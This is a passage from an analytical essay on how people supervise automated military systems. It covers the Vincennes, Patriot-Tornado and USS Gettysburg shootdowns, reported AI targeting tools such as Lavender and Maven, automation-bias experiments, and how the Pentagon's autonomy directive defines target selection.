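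The F-14 report came from a badly designed control. The identification supervisor aimed an IFF query at the airliner as it took off. The airliner flew on, but the query stayed aimed at the airfield for almost 90 seconds, because an operator had to move it by hand. A military aircraft on the ground probably answered, and unusual atmospheric conditions carried its signal to the ship. The supervisor mistook this signal for the airliner's reply. The main system, which matches replies to tracks, never recorded a military code for the airliner.

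The reports of a descent are harder to explain, because the petty officer who kept making them had a display that showed the aircraft climbing. Fogarty suggested that the petty officer might have called out only distances, which others took for heights. "Fifteen, twelve, ten" would sound plausible as thousands of feet. Two Navy medical officers suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which people who are sure of what is happening unconsciously make the evidence fit. Rogers's chief adviser on air defence passed the reports on without checking them against the display directly in front of him.

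 A glance at that display would have shown the climb. The large screens that Rogers was watching could not show height in real time.

The reviewing officers disagreed about how much this mattered. Crist thought the last report of a descent may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted it, because the aircraft had left a partly military airfield, was heading for the ship and hadn't answered any warnings. Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the ship's computer data.

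The airliner's silence was weaker evidence than it seemed. Its pilot was busy with the climb and with air traffic control, and probably wasn't listening to the distress frequency. The warnings also didn't make clear which aircraft they were for. But the crews' experience gave them reason to suspect a military aircraft. Of the 150 challenges US ships in the area had issued in the previous month, 125 went to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners.

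The airliner's track number also changed. Vincennes first shared the track over the data link as 4474, and the number then became 4131. At 06:52 an operator called up 4474 for five seconds and got a different aircraft, 110 miles away, at 11,900 feet and 448 knots. Anyone still using the old number could have read out the wrong aircraft's data. Fogarty found that no two aircraft had carried the airliner's new number at once, and ruled out a mix-up on the link. This doesn't quite exclude the possibility that someone used the old number by mistake. Vincennes later reported the airliner's speed as 445 knots, when it had been about 380. The resemblance to 448 may be a coincidence, and nothing in the inquiry shows that the operator passed the figure on.

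CNAS argues that better automation might have prevented the shooting, because the crew had too much to process. This is convincing for the aircraft's height, which the computer had right. But the ship had announced that it would fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned away, and a machine following that rule would have fired at 06:52. Rogers waited, partly because the ship had detected no fighter radar. This gave the crew about another minute and a half while the aircraft flew the next ten miles at 380 knots, but the information reaching Rogers got worse during that time.

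### A British Tornado and a Patriot battery

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a US Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from Iraq, killing its pilot and navigator. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Tornado had just begun its descent when the battery's computer wrongly displayed it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, coming straight at the crew. The crew sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query and got no answer. With about a minute to decide, they fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

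The Patriot's computer recognised missiles partly by how they flew. Its criteria were very broad because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and a descending Tornado met them. The British board of inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on what Iraq was known to have. If the crew had waited, the Tornado's path would have changed and the computer would probably have reclassified it. But waiting could have killed them if the target had been a real missile, and the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, with little practice in spotting false alarms.

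Several checks on the Tornado's IFF had also failed to reveal a fault. Ground staff tested its encrypted mode before take-off, the navigator checked the switches, and a British missile unit that regularly tested departing aircraft logged no problem. The board concluded that the power supply had most likely failed without triggering a cockpit warning. The crew had no reason to use the procedure for returning with a broken IFF.

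The battery was also poorly connected to its battalion headquarters. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it relied on a radio relay at a neighbouring battery. The board thought a wider picture of the airspace would probably have helped the crew recognise the Tornado as friendly. It also blamed the lack of codes for an unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. If the power failure had disabled every mode, those codes wouldn't have saved this aircraft.

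Less than two weeks later, another Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot. The British findings cover only the Tornado, so they can't show whether the same faults were responsible.

### USS Gettysburg and two Super Hornets

On the night of 21 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two US Navy F/A-18 Super Hornets returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. One missile destroyed a jet after its crew had ejected, and the other passed one or two plane lengths behind the second jet. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) gives a timeline from the Navy's investigation, in Greenwich time.

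The carrier launched strikes on the Houthis in Yemen at about 17:00. Link 16, the data link that connects ships and jets, was down from about 18:00 until just after 21:00. The Houthis struck back sooner than expected, and the strike group switched some of its jets to defence, which surprised Gettysburg's captain. As the aircraft returned, some messages went unacknowledged, and people aboard Gettysburg came to believe all friendly aircraft had landed. The two jets still in the air were labelled "unknown" instead of "friendly", and her crew mistook them for anti-ship cruise missiles.

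Gettysburg fired both missiles between 23:25 and 23:26. At 23:25 the strike group's lawyer noticed friendly symbols on an object the display had earlier shown as an enemy missile. Then someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain, the duty officer who could have halted the firing, did not order a halt for almost five minutes. For most of that time, an order would have come too late for these two jets, but the ship had also targeted a third.

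The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that many sources of information were failing at once. The ship's IFF had intermittent faults, including stale data and replies that didn't match other sensors' tracks. A helicopter landing had reduced the ship's radar coverage until shortly before the shots, and the radar plane overhead also had radar trouble. The Navy later found that the IFF software problem affected other ships too, and it has spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis.

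These faults had not been properly reported up the chain of command, according to The War Zone, and the people on watch didn't know the IFF wasn't working. A missing reply therefore seemed to tell them something about the aircraft, when the cause was their own equipment.

The investigators still blamed the captain, whose decision they found neither reasonable nor prudent. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025) reports that they also found that people across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the incident, and that the admiral in charge should have stopped the second shot. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) cites too little joint training and a lack of "forceful backup", the Navy's term for speaking up firmly when a colleague is making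 a mistake. Gettysburg had operated with the strike group on only seven of the 45 days before the shooting.

### Losses in 2026

The war with Iran has produced at least two more cases, but there is little public evidence about them. U.S. Central Command's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) announced that Kuwaiti air defences had mistakenly shot down three American F-15E fighters during Iranian air, missile and drone attacks. All six crew members survived. AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* reports that a Kuwaiti fighter responding to drones may have fired the missiles, though Central Command had not publicly confirmed this. If a fighter did fire them, the case provides little evidence about how a missile battery's crew supervises its system.

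On 4 December an American F-16 crashed near the Strait of Hormuz. *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* (Slayton, 2026) quotes a preliminary assessment that attributes the crash to another US aircraft. The full investigation continues. *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026) reports that the Pentagon will now say "incorrect targeting" instead of "friendly fire". The new term is slightly misleading for the older cases, in which the crews hit or nearly hit what they aimed at but had misidentified it.

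### People, machines and the connection between them

The three inquiries describe different mixtures of error.

| Case | People | Machine | Connection between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes | Reported a climbing aircraft as descending, and did not check | Recorded the right height and IFF code | The IFF query stayed on the airfield, and the main screens left out height |
| Patriot and Tornado | Trusted the label, as their training told them to | Classified a jet as a missile | The Tornado's crew had no warning that their IFF had failed |
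| Gettysburg | Fired despite signs of friendly aircraft, and were slow to order a halt | Had faults in IFF and Link 16 | The people on watch did not know that the IFF was not working |

The table's columns overlap because, for example, people wrote the Patriot's criteria and decided what Aegis would show on its large screens. But general advice about trusting machines is still of little use, since the Vincennes crew would have done better to believe their computer and the Patriot crew would have done better to doubt theirs. Experiments on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, address only the Patriot crew's kind of mistake.

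A supervisor needs to know which evidence is reliable at that moment and whether other evidence is independent of it. On Vincennes, several people reported a descent, but Crowe noted that they may not have reached that conclusion independently. An IFF display showing the time of the last correct reply from a known friendly aircraft might have helped Gettysburg's crew more than another source of tracks.

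The aircraft's flight paths made all three mistakes easier. The Tornado and the Super Hornets were flying home, so they were approaching the places the defences protected, much as an attacking missile would. The airliner's route took it towards Vincennes. An aircraft flying straight at the defenders is a natural warning sign, but much of the friendly traffic around an airfield or a carrier does the same.

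### Whether being on a network helped

Somebody else on the network had better information in at least two of these cases. The frigate USS Sides was about 18 miles from Vincennes. Some of its crew read the airliner's civil code and took it for a regular passenger flight, and people in its control room shouted about commercial aircraft. Its captain judged the aircraft no threat, but partly because it would not pass close to Sides and because F-14s had little ability to attack ships. The released text of the U.S. Department of Defense inquiry records no message passing any of this to Rogers. Sides' radios were working, since it broadcast a warning to the airliner. On Gettysburg's network, the lawyer saw the friendly symbols only as the shooting began.

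The Tornado shootdown best supports the view that a networked weapon is a subordinate under control. The Patriot battery was the most isolated of the three, and the board thought that better links would probably have helped. It is less clear that they would have helped within a minute, because someone at headquarters would have had to notice the label, recognise the Tornado and reach the crew before they fired.

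Vincennes is a better example for the network's critics. Rogers's superior, an admiral aboard a flagship in Bahrain, had no usable live data link, so he could not check the ship's reports. He agreed to the attack because the crew said the aircraft was an F-14. His approval added a senior officer's authority to the decision but no new information. The order to warn the aircraft first was useful in principle, but the airliner never responded.

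The mistake also spread beyond Vincennes. The tactical officer on Sides first paid attention to the track when Vincennes reported an F-14. After the shooting, Crowe told the public that the aircraft had been diving and was outside its usual air corridor. Fogarty's findings contradict both statements, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

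Rogers practised "command by negation", in which subordinates carry on unless the commander objects. This saves time, but it also makes silence dangerous, because a commander who is busy with gunboats seems to approve of whatever the air-defence team is doing. When an officer on Vincennes stood up and said the aircraft might be commercial, Rogers raised a hand in acknowledgement, and the team carried on.

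Critics of military networks would expect investigators to find that everyone followed procedure and that nobody had both the full picture and the power to stop the attack. The Patriot case fits this fairly well, but the Gettysburg case doesn't, because investigators there found people who had the information, time and authority to intervene. Being on the network gave them the chance to correct the mistake, but they had to notice it and say so within about a minute.

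### Errors that supervisors catch

These cases can't show how often supervisors fail, because an error usually has to destroy an aircraft before anybody publishes an inquiry. Suppose one navy's systems mislabel 100 friendly aircraft and its supervisors catch 95 of the errors, while another navy's systems mislabel five and its supervisors catch none. Each navy shoots down five aircraft and publishes five inquiries, so they look equally bad to outsiders.

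The reports include a few errors that were caught. Gettysburg targeted a third Super Hornet but never fired at it. In June 1988 the frigate USS Halyburton challenged a British Airways flight that was landing at Dubai. The ship did not fire, but the pilot turned as it directed and nearly hit another airliner.

The inquiries also leave out the risk of holding fire. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft mistakenly attacked the frigate USS Stark. The Navy then gave its commanders clearer authority to shoot before an attacker did, and reminded them of their duty to protect their crews. Rogers had Stark in mind a year later. Making supervisors more reluctant to fire would probably save some airliners and friendly jets, but it could also lead to the loss of some ships.

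Better evidence would have to come from ordinary watches, including those on which nothing went wrong. A navy could count how often someone corrected a hostile label before launch, and record how long the correction took and what information prompted it. Part of this was possible in 1988, since Vincennes's tapes preserved the button presses of many console operators. The tapes did not preserve those of Rogers or the two senior officers advising on the fight, so the record of what the supervisors looked at depends largely on their memories.

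## Whether approving a machine's target list amounts to deciding

The Patriot crew in Kuwait had about a minute to judge one wrong label. An officer who approves targets from a computer's list may spend less than that on each one, dozens of times a day. If he approves whatever the software proposes, he may decide no more about the targets than a notary who stamps a will decides about who inherits. This is true even though a human is in the loop, since a person orders every strike and the weapon can be an ordinary bomb carried by an ordinary aircraft.

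### How a target gets onto the list

Software that recommends targets must first combine data that sensors and agencies store in different formats. In 2024 the US command for the Middle East used 179 data sources in its system, Maven, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*. Programs then search the data for possible targets. For example, a program that recognises objects in video puts a yellow box around a vehicle on the user's screen, and a person can confirm or correct the label. Once the user selects a target, Maven can rank the aircraft and other weapons that could attack it. The user compares their distance, fuel and time to strike, and can order the attack from the same screen.

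Combining sources can make weak evidence look strong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one truck in a hundred carries an enemy radar. For one truck, a receiver detects pulses that are 20 times more likely if it carries a radar, and an image program reports a shape that is 10 times more likely if it does. If the two clues are independent, the odds that the truck carries a radar are 1/99 × 20 × 10 ≈ 2, which is a probability of about 67 per cent. But if the image program reported the shape only because it had used the pulses as evidence of a radar, the second clue adds nothing and the probability is about 17 per cent, though software that treats the clues as independent will still display 67 per cent.

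Scoring people is harder, because nobody can write a target profile for membership of an armed group as they can for a radar. Human Rights Watch (2024) describes positive-unlabelled learning, which an Israeli intelligence officer presented in 2023 as a way of "finding new terrorists". Engineers give the program data about people whom the military already suspects and leave everyone else unlabelled. The program finds traits the suspects share and searches for them in the rest of the population. A 2021 book by the head of Israel's signals intelligence unit suggests that such traits might include sharing a chat group with a suspect or repeatedly changing phones or addresses. The resulting score measures how much someone resembles the original suspects, so a person who changes phones because of the war may also get a higher score.

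Officers set a threshold, and everyone the program scores above it becomes a possible target. People can check whose data trained the program, where the threshold lies and how a sample of the results turned out, but these checks concern a policy that applies to thousands. To check a particular target, they have to read the raw intelligence behind the proposal or, just before the strike, confirm that the target is there and find out who else is.

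### The Lavender investigation

The best-known account of such a system in use is *Lavender*, which the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham published in April 2024. It drew on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the Gaza war. They said that a program called Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. At its peak, the program marked about 37,000 people as suspects, most of them junior.

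Before the war, the army followed a long procedure to approve one person as a target. An officer had to establish that the person was a senior member of Hamas's military wing, find out where they lived and learn when they were at home. After the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, the army decided to target members of any rank, but it had too few analysts to follow this procedure for tens of thousands of people.

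About two weeks into the war, according to the officers, staff checked by hand a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had marked and found that 90 per cent belonged to Hamas. The army then approved the lists for general use, and officers no longer had to ask why the program had marked somebody or look at the raw data. One senior officer, whom Abraham calls B., spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man, since the armed groups have no women in their military wings. In the English text, which Longreads (2024) excerpted, a source says the staff were often no more than a "rubber stamp".

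Checking for a man's name or voice would catch some of the program's mistakes, but not the one B. thought most common, where a militant had given his phone to a son, an older brother or another man. Nor would it rule out a male police officer or civil defence worker whose pattern of calls was similar to a militant's.

Lack of time can't fully explain such a short check. B. handled dozens of targets a day, and checking sixty targets for 20 seconds each takes only twenty minutes. B. may have had plenty of other work, but another officer said the checks were short because a junior militant wasn't worth an analyst's time. If that is right, the army could have checked each target for longer and chose not to.

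The 10 per cent error rate is also uncertain, mainly because the threshold moved. B. said that superiors kept demanding more targets, and that on days when too few people scored highly enough, the staff attacked people with lower scores. A test at one threshold doesn't give the error rate at a lower one. Sampling error is a minor problem by comparison. If the sample contained 300 people, the true rate was probably between about 7 and 13 per cent.

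The share of errors on a target list can change quickly. Gaza had about 2.3 million residents. Suppose 30,000 of them belonged to armed groups and the program marked 90 per cent of those, or 27,000 people. If it also marked 1 per cent of everybody else, it would add 22,700 people, and 46 per cent of the list would be wrong. To keep errors to 10 per cent of the list, it could mark only about one in 760 of the others. Slightly lowering the threshold for marking someone can therefore add far more civilians than militants.

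### The Israeli military's denial

The IDF, Israel's military, rejected much of this in a statement to the Guardian. The accounts differ on four main points.

| | Officers in Abraham's investigation | The Israeli military |
|---|---|---|
| What Lavender is | A program that scores people and marks suspects | A database for cross-referencing intelligence, and not a list of confirmed operatives who may be attacked |
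| Artificial intelligence | It learned the traits of known militants and searched for them in the population | The military uses no AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict who is one |
| What an analyst does | Confirms that the target is male | Independently verifies that each target meets the legal definition and the military's own rules |
| Civilian deaths | The army allowed up to 15 or 20 for each junior militant | Commanders assess the expected harm separately for each target |

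Both accounts of the analyst's task could be true, because the military describes what its directives require, the officers describe what they did, and staff under pressure don't always follow directives. The two accounts of the AI are harder to reconcile. The 2023 presentation described a machine-learning tool that rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to be associated with a militant group. Human Rights Watch believes this was either Lavender or another tool built on the same technology.

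Later reporting supports the general picture more than the details. The international law blog article *Expedient or Reckless?* (Opinio Juris, 2024) says the military doesn't appear to deny using digital tools to produce targets on a large scale. In a later NZ Herald investigation based on more than a dozen interviews, some sources argued that automation had made it easier to generate many targets quickly, including low-level militants. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence institute RUSI, concluded that the military seemed to have used AI more for speed than for accuracy, but that nobody could fully judge the claims without access to the systems.

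So there is good evidence that Israel had a tool that rated people and that automation increased the supply of targets. The figures of 20 seconds and 10 per cent still depend on claims by unnamed officers. Meyer (2024) summarised these claims for Fortune in *Israel’s reported use of AI in its Gaza war* and added that the magazine couldn't verify them.

### Maven, from exercises to the war with Iran

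*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024), a study for the Washington research centre CSET, describes how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed the Maven Smart System in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. With Maven, a targeting cell of about 20 people matched the performance of the cell of more than 2,000 that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Army leaders hoped to make a thousand "high-quality decisions" in an hour, counting decisions to dismiss targets as well as to choose them.

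The comparison is between an exercise and a war, and it is about efficiency, so it can't show whether the 20 people made as few mistakes as the 2,000 would have, or noticed as many. It is also out of date as a description of Maven, since CSIS reports that features in development in 2024 are now widely used across the services.

On 9 March 2026, the deputy secretary of defense ordered that Maven become a programme of record, which gives it a lasting place in the Pentagon's budget. Katrina Manson, a journalist who wrote a book about Maven, told Tech Policy Press that every US combatant command uses it and that it supported operations against Iran. CSIS writes that the United States used it to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of that war, ten times what had been possible before. Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026) traces the figure of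 1,000 to the Washington Post. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, writes that the joint American and Israeli campaign had hit 13,000 targets after a month. A Foreign Policy In Focus commentary, *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), counts 13,500 US strikes, almost all supported by Maven, and links to Reuters for the number.

Maven's "support" might mean that it found a target no analyst had noticed, or only that it displayed on a map a building analysts had studied for years. The second was probably common on the first day, because forces usually begin a campaign with targets they have already prepared. The totals therefore don't show that software chose 13,000 targets. They also don't show how long anyone looked at each one or how many proposals the staff refused.

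Other claims are less certain. News reports say the Pentagon used Anthropic's language model Claude through Maven during the war, and Rosen, in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures*, mentions reports that the Pentagon relied on it extensively. An unnamed official told Manson that language models make targeting five times faster, in addition to a tenfold gain from image recognition. Neither the reports nor the official's estimate shows what Claude contributed to a particular strike.

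The deadly strike on a school in Minab requires the most caution. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, reports a Ukrainian drone developer's view that the strike exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. This opinion doesn't establish that Maven proposed the school as a target or that someone approved it without checking.

### Experiments on trust in machines

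Automation bias would explain why someone might approve a bad target even with time to refuse it. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) reports the largest experiment on this bias in a military setting. Horowitz and Kahn asked about 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, gave them advice from either an AI or a human analyst, and measured whether they changed their answers.

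People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to the algorithm. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among those who knew the most. Reliance on the machine also depended on the difficulty of the task and on whether the researchers had described the adviser as highly competent.

If officers behave the same way, a short course on AI could do more harm than none, because it might move people from suspicion to overconfidence. But Horowitz and Kahn couldn't randomly assign how much people knew about AI, so some other trait of those who knew a little might explain the result. Their participants were members of the public, and nobody died if they were wrong. Officers have more training and more reason to be careful, though they may also have a superior asking for more targets.

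An older laboratory study more closely resembles approving a bad proposal. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight task. Some had a very reliable but imperfect automated aid. These students missed events it didn't flag, and followed its wrong advice even when other instruments, which they knew to be completely reliable, contradicted it. So independent evidence on the screen isn't always enough, because people also have to look at it and believe it.

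These experiments show that automation bias exists and varies in strength, but they can't be used to estimate what share of bad targets a trained reviewer in a headquarters would catch. To estimate that, researchers would have to give serving officers realistic target lists with known errors, under time limits like those of a real operation.

### How many errors a review removes

If a share *e* of the proposals is wrong and reviewers catch a share *c* of the wrong ones, then the share of proposals that are both wrong and approved is

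*e* × (1 − *c*)

Suppose that 10 per cent of the machine's proposals are wrong and reviewers catch a fifth of those errors. In a list of 1,000 proposals, they would stop 20 of the 100 errors and approve the other 80, which is 8 per cent of the list. To reduce that to 1 per cent, they would have to catch nine errors in ten.

Better software lowers the share of proposals that are wrong, but it may also lower the share of errors that reviewers catch. If only 2 per cent of proposals are wrong, reviewers who almost never see an error may stop looking for one. If they catch 5 per cent of the errors, the final error rate is 1.9 per cent, far better than the earlier 8 per cent, although the reviewers now contribute almost nothing. An army could reasonably prefer this system, but it couldn't then credit the list's accuracy to the person who approves it.

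The time available is just as easy to calculate. With *r* reviewers and *p* proposals an hour, each proposal gets

3,600 × *r* / *p* seconds

if one person reviews each proposal and the reviewers do nothing else.

| Proposals per hour | 5 reviewers | 20 reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| 42 (about 1,000 a day) | 7 minutes | 29 minutes |
| 200 | 90 seconds | 6 minutes |
| 1,000 | 18 seconds | 72 seconds |

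If two people must review each proposal, each has half the time shown. The bottom row shows the rate the Army hopes to reach, a thousand decisions an hour. A cell of 20 making all of those decisions would have 72 seconds for each, and less if some of the 20 were assigning weapons or assessing damage. The top row is roughly the pace of the first day in Iran. Twenty reviewers working around the clock could have spent almost half an hour on each of 1,000 targets, so that pace is equally compatible with careful review and with none.

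Averages also overstate the time available for each review when proposals arrive in bursts. If half of a day's 1,000 proposals arrive in one hour, 20 reviewers can spend at most 144 seconds on each without letting the queue grow.

### When approval is a decision

In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, points out that an inattentive reviewer can still be "in the loop", because the usual phrase sets no minimum for what that person must know or do. DiNapoli would replace it with a test of control, under which a person must remain able to understand and shape a system's outcomes.

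DiNapoli gives the example of an analyst who asks an AI platform for ten priority targets. The analyst has some influence over the list through careful wording of the request, but DiNapoli says nobody meaningfully controls the platform if its own developers don't understand how it produces its answers. However, control doesn't require a person to repeat the machine's work. People can also exercise control by testing the system beforehand or overseeing its results, and the less they do at one stage, the more they must do at another.

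The comparison with a conductor is only partly helpful, because a conductor can hear a wrong note but a reviewer who sees a name, a score and a box marked "male" has no way of telling a wrong target from a right one.

If the officers' account of Lavender is true, a person or committee measured its error rate, accepted it, and moved the threshold up and down as the demand for targets changed. Whoever did this could understand and shape the outcomes, as the test requires, perhaps well enough to satisfy DiNapoli. B., who had 20 seconds for each target, could do neither. The army made the real decision two weeks into the war, when it approved the lists wholesale, and B.'s later approvals were closer to clerical work. People who want a human to judge each attack would say their rule forbids exactly this.

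For B.'s approval to count as a decision about the person on the list, B. would have needed time to read the intelligence and also independent evidence to check it against. If the program wrongly marked a man because of a phone, rechecking the phone's records will repeat the mistake, but a recent report of who was carrying the phone might reveal it.

The reviewer must also be free and willing to refuse. B. recalled superiors shouting for more targets. A reviewer in that position may have the authority to refuse but still expect consequences for using it, especially if refusing requires a written explanation and approving requires one click. A headquarters could reverse this by requiring the explanation for approvals instead.

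A record of refusals would show whether human review works. Reviewers can't catch more errors than the number of proposals they refuse. If 10 per cent of proposals are wrong and reviewers refuse 2 per cent, they have caught at most a fifth of the errors, even if every refusal was correct. The record has to include reasons, because a reviewer could reach the same refusal rate by refusing proposals at random. A headquarters could also plant proposals that it knows to be wrong and count how many the reviewers approve. Airports test baggage screeners in a similar way, by inserting images of weapons into scans.

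### Ninety seconds

Deliberate planning may allow time for all this, but a fleeting target often doesn't. A 2026 article in The Cove, the Australian Army's forum for professional discussion, describes a commander who receives a recommendation at 02:47. The software comes from an ally, whose intelligence staff have spent sixteen hours studying the target's movements. The commander has never met them. The screen shows a confidence of 0.94. The commander has 90 seconds to authorise the strike, and the legal officer has 30 of those seconds to give advice.

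The commander asks whether the ally's standard or Australia's applies, puts a question to the ally's staff and authorises the strike. It goes as planned, and the commander thinks about it for six months. According to the article, the law of armed conflict still applies in full, but published Australian doctrine doesn't yet set out what a commander must do to comply when a machine has written the recommendation. The commander had to improvise a procedure and was lucky that it was the right one.

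The article offers five draft procedures for units to try:

- The operator reads out the recommendation, its confidence score, the model and the origin of the data, and the commander acknowledges each.
- Staff flag recommendations that rest on doubtful data or on a recently updated model.
- A second person must approve strikes above a set level of risk.
- The legal officer asks five set questions, starting with whether the target is lawful on evidence independent of the AI.
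- The unit records the model, the confidence and the checks for a later review.

The legal officer's first question is the best part of the proposal, but it is hard to fit in because five questions in 30 seconds leave six seconds for each question and its answer. Nobody can gather independent evidence in six seconds, so the staff must have it ready before the 30 seconds begin. If they don't, the truthful answer is no, and the article reminds commanders that they can say so.

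If the software is well calibrated, about six in a hundred recommendations with a confidence of 0.94 are wrong. But the calibration comes from earlier tests, and the commander can't tell in 90 seconds whether tonight's weather, terrain and enemy resemble the ones in those tests, so the score may be less informative than it looks. The flag for updated models is useful because an update can change how often recommendations scored 0.94 are wrong, and the score itself wouldn't show that.

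Some of the hurry is also avoidable. In air defence, the crew must act before the missile arrives. For a person or vehicle on a target list, the deadline is often the moment when the attacker will lose sight of the target. Missing that deadline means losing a chance to strike, which a commander can accept more easily than a ship's captain can accept being hit.

### Can the software make people more careful?

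Defenders of these systems reply that the alternative, a human staff, also has faults. B. made this argument about Lavender, saying that a statistical mechanism was more trustworthy than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Filler, in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, shares Omand's view that a machine's log can make it easier to hold a commander to account. But Filler adds that the log is not enough, because somebody still has to answer for the decision, and that a commander who treats a recommendation as binding has surrendered judgement rather than delegated work.

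Software can also give staff more time to think. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran Project Maven, said in 2026 that analysts used to spend about 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it. In a ten-hour shift, that leaves 18 minutes. If software halved the collection time and analysts spent the time saved studying their targets, they would have more than five hours for analysis.

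Some evidence suggests that users notice faults when they have the chance. Probasco describes how soldiers in the Scarlet Dragon exercises saw an algorithm performing worse as the weather changed and worked with its developers to improve it. The exercises ran alongside a 90-day cycle of development and testing, so a complaint could lead to a repair. A reviewer may not get a repair as quickly during a war.

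Filler goes further and argues that commanders are not blameless if they keep to a slower, less discriminating human process when a more precise system is available, because they accept civilian deaths that the system might have prevented. This follows if the system is more precise, but the public evidence for that is weak. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis of the early American use of military AI in Somalia for the monitoring group Airwars, found that civilian harm rose when the AI was introduced, with no evidence that the AI reduced it. Looser rules or more strikes in the same period could also explain the rise, so it doesn't prove that Maven caused the harm. Still, it counts against the assumption that the benefit has already appeared.

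Critics of military networks expect armed forces to spend the time they save on more attacks, and some evidence supports them. A Pentagon strategy memorandum of January 2026, which Rosen quotes, states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that forces are using targeting systems mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible. If so, even a large gain in accuracy may not protect civilians. Suppose a staff without the software attacks 50 targets a day and gets 5 per cent of them wrong, which is two or three wrongful strikes. With the software it attacks 1,000 a day and gets 2 per cent wrong, which is 20 wrongful strikes, even though the error rate has fallen by more than half.

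## Where the rules draw the line between weapon and network

A headquarters could attack a thousand targets a day from a computer's list without using anything diplomats would call an autonomous weapon, because the software only recommends targets. Rules on autonomous weapons apply to weapons, so their drafters must decide what counts as part of the weapon. For version B of the radar hunter, which receives updates, the weapon might be the munition alone, the munition and the computers that guide it, or the whole chain from the patrol aircraft to the warhead.

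The main test in the Pentagon's directive on autonomy is who picked the target. Some contracts between AI companies and the Pentagon look at where the software runs, and the draft definition in the UN talks looks at which components work together. These tests can produce different results for the same attack.

### A particular radar or any radar

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), classifies weapons by what the operator does, and it defines the operator as a person. A weapon that picks its own targets counts as autonomous even if it is "operator-supervised", meaning a person can stop it before it does unacceptable damage. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only individual targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected.

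The directive's examples of a specific target group are a particular flight of enemy aircraft, formation of tanks or flotilla. A general class, such as one model of tank, doesn't qualify. "Any radar of this type in the box" describes a class, so version B is an autonomous weapon, though a supervised one because it has an abort link.

The officer in charge of buying B might dispute this, arguing that the patrol aircraft detected one particular radar, the staff chose it, and B only has to find it again. The directive does accept some munitions that lock on after launch as semi-autonomous, if the users' procedures maximize the chance that the seeker will encounter only the chosen targets when it switches on. A missile could plausibly meet that condition if it switches on its seeker over a small patch of sea a few minutes after someone reported a warship there. This is much less plausible for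 B over 400 square kilometres and two hours, especially since it couldn't tell the chosen radar from another of the same make.

*The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) gives a harder case. A brigade sends a drone swarm against a particular tank formation that aircraft saw twenty minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. According to Tan, it is unclear whether the swarm may then hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. At an assumed 30 km/h, they could be anywhere in a circle of about 314 square kilometres, along with other tanks that nobody selected. If the swarm hunts for them there, it is searching for something very like a class of targets, although the commander approved an attack on a particular group.

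Tan wants the Pentagon to specify how tightly bounded a group must be. Tan calls even Israel's Harpy, a munition that hunts for radars, only "arguably" autonomous. If experts are unsure how to classify the Harpy, a definition that looks precise still leaves much to the judgment of whoever applies it.

### What it means to select a target

The directive defines target selection as identifying an individual target or a specific group for engagement. Under this definition, choosing a class of target isn't selection, even though officers may have spent months on it. In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the international lawyer Sari (2026) examines how this definition differs from the way staffs work. In military doctrine, as Ekelhof also found, staffs select targets by narrowing the candidates over many stages, and an autonomous weapon does only the last part.

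This makes the word "select" hard to use in a rule. If it includes the human choice of a category, then no weapon selects targets without people, and a government could argue that the rule covers none of its weapons. If it means only finding an instance of that category, the weapon does select by itself, but the definition leaves out most of what people contributed. Sari argues that neither identification nor selection is fully automated, even in a genuinely autonomous weapon. Drafters should therefore focus less on whether "and" or "or" joins the listed functions and more on how work is divided between the operator and the system.

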